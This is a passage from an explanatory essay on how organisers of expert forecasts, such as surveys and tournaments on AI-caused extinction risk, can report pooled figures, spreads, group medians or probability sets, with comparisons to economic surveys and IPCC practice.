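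AI Impacts chooses its sample more systematically, by emailing researchers who published at six leading venues. For the latest survey, it sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, a 10% response rate. Its researchers think employees of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less than they used to. The 2023 survey drew public criticism, including Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the leader of the surveys replies that people underrate the method because of misunderstandings.

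A low response rate leaves room for a large bias, though it does not prove that a survey is biased. The 10% who answered the latest survey gave an average risk of 18.3%. If the other 90% would have given 5% on average, the mean for everyone invited would be 6.3%. If they would have answered as the respondents did, it would still be 18.3%. The organiser could learn which figure is closer to the mean for everyone invited by interviewing a random sample of the people who did not reply, but not by changing the pooling rule.

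## Reporting disagreement instead of one number

The organiser has to decide whether to publish one pooled forecast, the spread of the individual forecasts, or both. For the tournament's question about AI causing human extinction by 2100, the pooled forecast might be 1.7%, the arithmetic mean of the superforecasters' median (0.38%) and the AI experts' median (3%).

### The case for one number

One writer on existential risk said that on most questions he reads the pooled forecast on Metaculus or Manifold and more or less believes it. He wanted a similar figure for threats to humanity, especially those he knew little about, such as engineered pandemics, but found no pooled forecast he trusted.

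His wish is reasonable, because anyone who has to act must weigh costs against probabilities. A government that buys the risk-reducing measure from the earlier example acts as if the risk from AI is above the break-even point of 1%, and one that declines acts as if it is below. This assumption is harder to see when the government doesn't name a probability.

Readers will also combine the numbers themselves. A journalist who sees 0.38% and 3% may write "about 2%", "up to 3%" or "less than 1%", and nobody can check how he chose. If the organiser publishes a combined figure and the rule that produced it, other people can try a different rule or compare the figure with next year's.

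The rule for combining forecasts needs to be visible because it can change the result a great deal. When the writer checked Metaculus, the Community Prediction on one series of questions implied a 12.2% chance that the world's population would fall by more than 95% by 2100. The Metaculus Prediction, which used track records, implied 3.7%. The site's most active question on extinction gave 0.3%. Extinction is a different event, since a collapse could leave survivors, but someone who opened only one of the pages would get a very different impression of the danger from someone who opened another.

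The replies did not give the writer the figure he wanted. One commenter warned that people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take part in forecasts of it, and another recommended forecasts about AI from a group called Samotsvety. The writer cited a Metaculus user who thought one of his own comments had arguably moved the community's estimates by about 10%. He trusted his own numbers, including 50% for AI, more than any pooled forecast.

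### What one number hides

A pooled figure that falls between two clusters may be nobody's view, like the 10.1% midway between the sceptics and the concerned experts in the eight-week debate. Zarnowitz and Lambros (1987), in *Consensus and Uncertainty in Economic Prediction*, note that there may be no meaningful consensus when forecasts are very spread out or have several peaks. A figure such as 1.7% also looks like a measurement, and a reader could easily assume that most forecasters gave answers between 1% and 3%.

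The single figure also leaves out how much it would be worth to settle the dispute. Suppose the government thinks the superforecasters and the experts are equally likely to be right. If the experts are right, buying the measure brings a net gain of twice its price. If the superforecasters are right, it loses 62% of the price. The average gain is 69% of the price, so the government should buy. But if it could first learn which group was right, it would buy only if the experts were, and its average gain would rise to 100% of the price. Learning this is therefore worth up to 31% of the price. If everyone had said 1.69%, the average gain from buying would also be 69%, but there would be no dispute to settle.

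In practice, this advantage of the spread is smaller, because even one of the best questions from the eight-week debate would hardly have narrowed the gap by 2030.

### Ways to publish the spread

One advocate of the geometric mean of odds recommends publishing the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles along with the number of forecasts, which takes one line. Readers can judge from the number of forecasts how easily a few people could have moved the result. But the percentiles can hide a split. If half a panel says 0.12% and the other half says 20%, the three percentiles are 0.12%, 10.1% and 20%. If the answers are spread evenly from 0 to 20%, the percentiles are 2%, 10% and 18%. A reader would hardly guess from the first set that nobody gave a forecast near 10%.

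Reporting a separate median for each group shows how the groups disagree, if the organiser knows which groups to compare. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence for governments, does this for the chance that AI progress speeds up enough to fit six years of advances into two. The median was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters. Group medians still leave out the differences within each group, which in the tournament were larger than the differences between groups.

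A histogram shows all the forecasts, but on an ordinary axis from 0 to 100%, about half of the superforecasters' answers on AI extinction fall in one clump near zero. A logarithmic axis gives every factor of ten the same width, so it separates 1 in 1,000 from 1 in a million. It has no place for zero, so forecasts of exactly zero need their own bar. It also exaggerates differences that rarely matter, since the step from 1 in 10 billion to 1 in a billion looks as large as the step from 1% to 10%.

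The organiser can also publish the questions that account for the disagreement. Bengio and colleagues report that the forecast of faster progress rose to 18% in scenarios where AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. This is presumably the superforecasters' figure, because the experts were already at 20%. If so, much of the superforecasters' doubt was about whether AI would become that capable, and readers can follow that for themselves.

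Sarma and colleagues go further and sort forecasts of artificial general intelligence into three views instead of averaging them. People with the first view expect larger models and more computing power to be enough by the late 2020s or early 2030s. Those with the second think new methods are needed, which could take until the 2050s or later. Those with the third expect the economy to change slowly even if the technology arrives soon. Averaging all three groups' dates would mix forecasts of when the technology will arrive with forecasts of when the economy will change.

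Sorting by view does not remove the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, in the same organisations, using the same data and definitions, often reach very different conclusions. They advise planners to use forecasts to choose which scenarios to prepare for, as defence planners do with wars whose probability they can't agree on. That works for contingency plans, but planners still have to divide a budget among the scenarios.

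### Sets of probabilities

A more radical option, known as imprecise probability, is to report a set of probabilities without choosing one. For the tournament, the set might run from 0.38% to 3%. Under one interpretation, someone with this set would pay up to $0.38 for a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens, would sell one for $3 or more, and would do neither at prices in between. Someone with a single probability of 1.7% would buy below $1.70 and sell above it.

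The set is enough to settle some decisions. If a measure is worth its price only when the risk is above 5%, it is a bad purchase for every probability in the set. A measure that needs a risk above only 0.1% is a good purchase for all of them. When the threshold is 1%, the probabilities in the set fall on both sides of it, and the government needs another rule. A cautious rule uses the highest probability in the set, here 3%, and so the government buys the measure. But if the organiser built the set from individual answers, under this rule one person who was certain of extinction would decide every purchase.

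New evidence may not shrink the set either. News that triples the odds raises a forecast of 0.38% to 1.1% and a forecast of 3% to 8.5%, and the odds at the top are still eight times the odds at the bottom. The set narrows only if the evidence counts against one end of it, so someone has to judge which forecasts to drop, much as they would have to choose weights for a pool.

### Does disagreement measure uncertainty?

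Readers may take the spread of the forecasts to show how uncertain the outcome is. Economists can test this because the surveys of professional forecasters in the United States and Europe ask each person for both a best guess and a probability distribution (Clements, Rich and Tracy, 2022, *Surveys of Professionals*). They can compare disagreement, which is the spread of the best guesses, with uncertainty, which is the width of the distributions.

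Zarnowitz and Lambros found that forecasters' best guesses were generally less spread out than the average forecaster's own distribution, especially for the near future. Disagreement therefore usually understated the uncertainty that the forecasters reported.

*Measuring Forecast Uncertainty by Disagreement* splits total uncertainty into disagreement among forecasters and the variability they expect from future shocks that affect them all. Suppose economists' best guesses for growth have a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and shared shocks have one of 1.2 points. The variances add, so the total standard deviation is √(0.09 + 1.44), or about 1.24 points, four times the disagreement. If the shocks double in size and the best guesses stay the same, total uncertainty almost doubles to 2.4 points, but disagreement is still 0.3. Disagreement is therefore a better guide to total uncertainty when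 conditions are stable.

In a study of the European Central Bank's survey, Rich found that the relationship between disagreement and uncertainty was too weak to matter economically, even when the volatility of the economy changed. Liberty Street Economics' *What Does Disagreement Tell Us about Uncertainty?* (2015) also concludes that disagreement is not generally a good proxy for uncertainty. However, *Disagreement versus uncertainty* (2016) finds that the spread of forecasts can help to predict the distribution of U.S. economic data if the model uses it sparingly. A model with one parameter did well.

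These results are about quantities, whereas a probability already includes the forecaster's uncertainty about whether the event will happen. The warning about narrow spreads still applies, because people who rely on the same sources can agree and all be wrong. A wide spread is more informative, because if one person says 1 in 100 billion and another is nearly certain, at least one of them is badly wrong.

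### What official bodies do

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has rules for choosing between describing a range of views and giving a collective one. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, tell each team of authors to decide early where to do each. The teams rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. When evidence is limited and agreement is low, they report only those ratings. They may publish percentiles from a formal survey of experts only if they have high confidence in the result, and they must explain the method.

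Under these rules, human extinction caused by AI would probably get no probability, only the words "limited evidence, low agreement". The IPCC's scale of likelihood terms would not help much, because it gives a forecast of 1 in a trillion the same label as one of 1 in 200. That label, "exceptionally unlikely", means 0 to 1% and would apply to the superforecasters' median. The experts' median would only qualify as "very unlikely", which means 0 to 10%.

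Both choices have caused trouble for the IPCC. According to *Uncertainty* (2022), a history of the panel's wording, the Fourth Assessment Report left out estimates of rapid ice-sheet flow, which was seriously disputed, though its authors noted the omission. Levee planners needed to know about the higher projections. Careful wording has caused problems too. When governments approved a 2021 climate summary sentence by sentence, Saudi Arabia's delegates repeatedly challenged phrases that had no number or standard term attached, which slowed the meeting and raised doubts about the findings. The panel kept the 2010 guidance for that report, despite criticism that authors had applied it inconsistently, which Janzwood notes in *Confident, likely, or both?*.

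Bengio and colleagues give no probability that people will lose control of AI systems. They write that expert opinion "varies greatly" and trace the disagreement to different views about what future systems will be able to do, how they will behave and where people will deploy them. They describe four scenarios for AI progress by 2030, from a standstill to systems that match people at most tasks, and call all four plausible without saying how likely each one is. Leaving out probabilities avoids false precision, but because they also leave out how many experts hold each view, a reader can't tell whether the experts are evenly divided or a few dissent from the rest.

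Wording affects readers too. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that people take a 10% chance of dying as worse news than a 90% chance of surviving, and that readers may interpret words like "unlikely" differently depending on how serious the outcome is. "Unlikely" could therefore suggest one probability for a wet summer and another for human extinction, which is a good reason to print the number beside the word. These findings don't show how people react when experts disagree.

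For example, the writer who wanted a single forecast had a much higher estimate than the tournament experts' 3%, and he noticed that reading theirs had not changed his mind. Another commentator reasoned that he need not change his estimate, since neither the experts nor the superforecasters had changed theirs after hearing each other. Both men already had strong views, so they may not be typical, but published disagreement evidently gives such readers an easy reason to keep their opinions.

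### One result written two ways

As a single figure, the tournament's result could read as follows:

> Forecasters put the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 at 1.7%.

As a spread, it could read:

In 2022, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. Answers within each group differed by factors of thousands or more. Few people changed their minds after months of discussion.

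Someone who reads the first version would buy the measure that pays off above 1%, perhaps without thinking further. The second version shows that the decision depends on whom to trust. With a weighted average of the two medians, buying makes sense only if the experts get more than 24% of the weight.

The first version can also mislead anyone who compares risks. By one analyst's count, the tournament's nuclear experts gave a 3% chance of extinction from nuclear war by 2100, and the superforecasters gave 0.074%. The same averaging gives 1.5%, which makes AI and nuclear war look almost equally dangerous, although the superforecasters thought AI was five times as dangerous. The averages are close because the experts in each field gave 3% for their own subject, and that figure is so much larger than the superforecasters' that it largely determines both averages.

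The second version is longer, and a headline writer will probably pick one of its numbers. An organiser can reduce that risk by putting a pooled figure and the rule used to calculate it at the top, with the spread directly below. Readers can calculate 1.7% from the two medians, but not the reverse.
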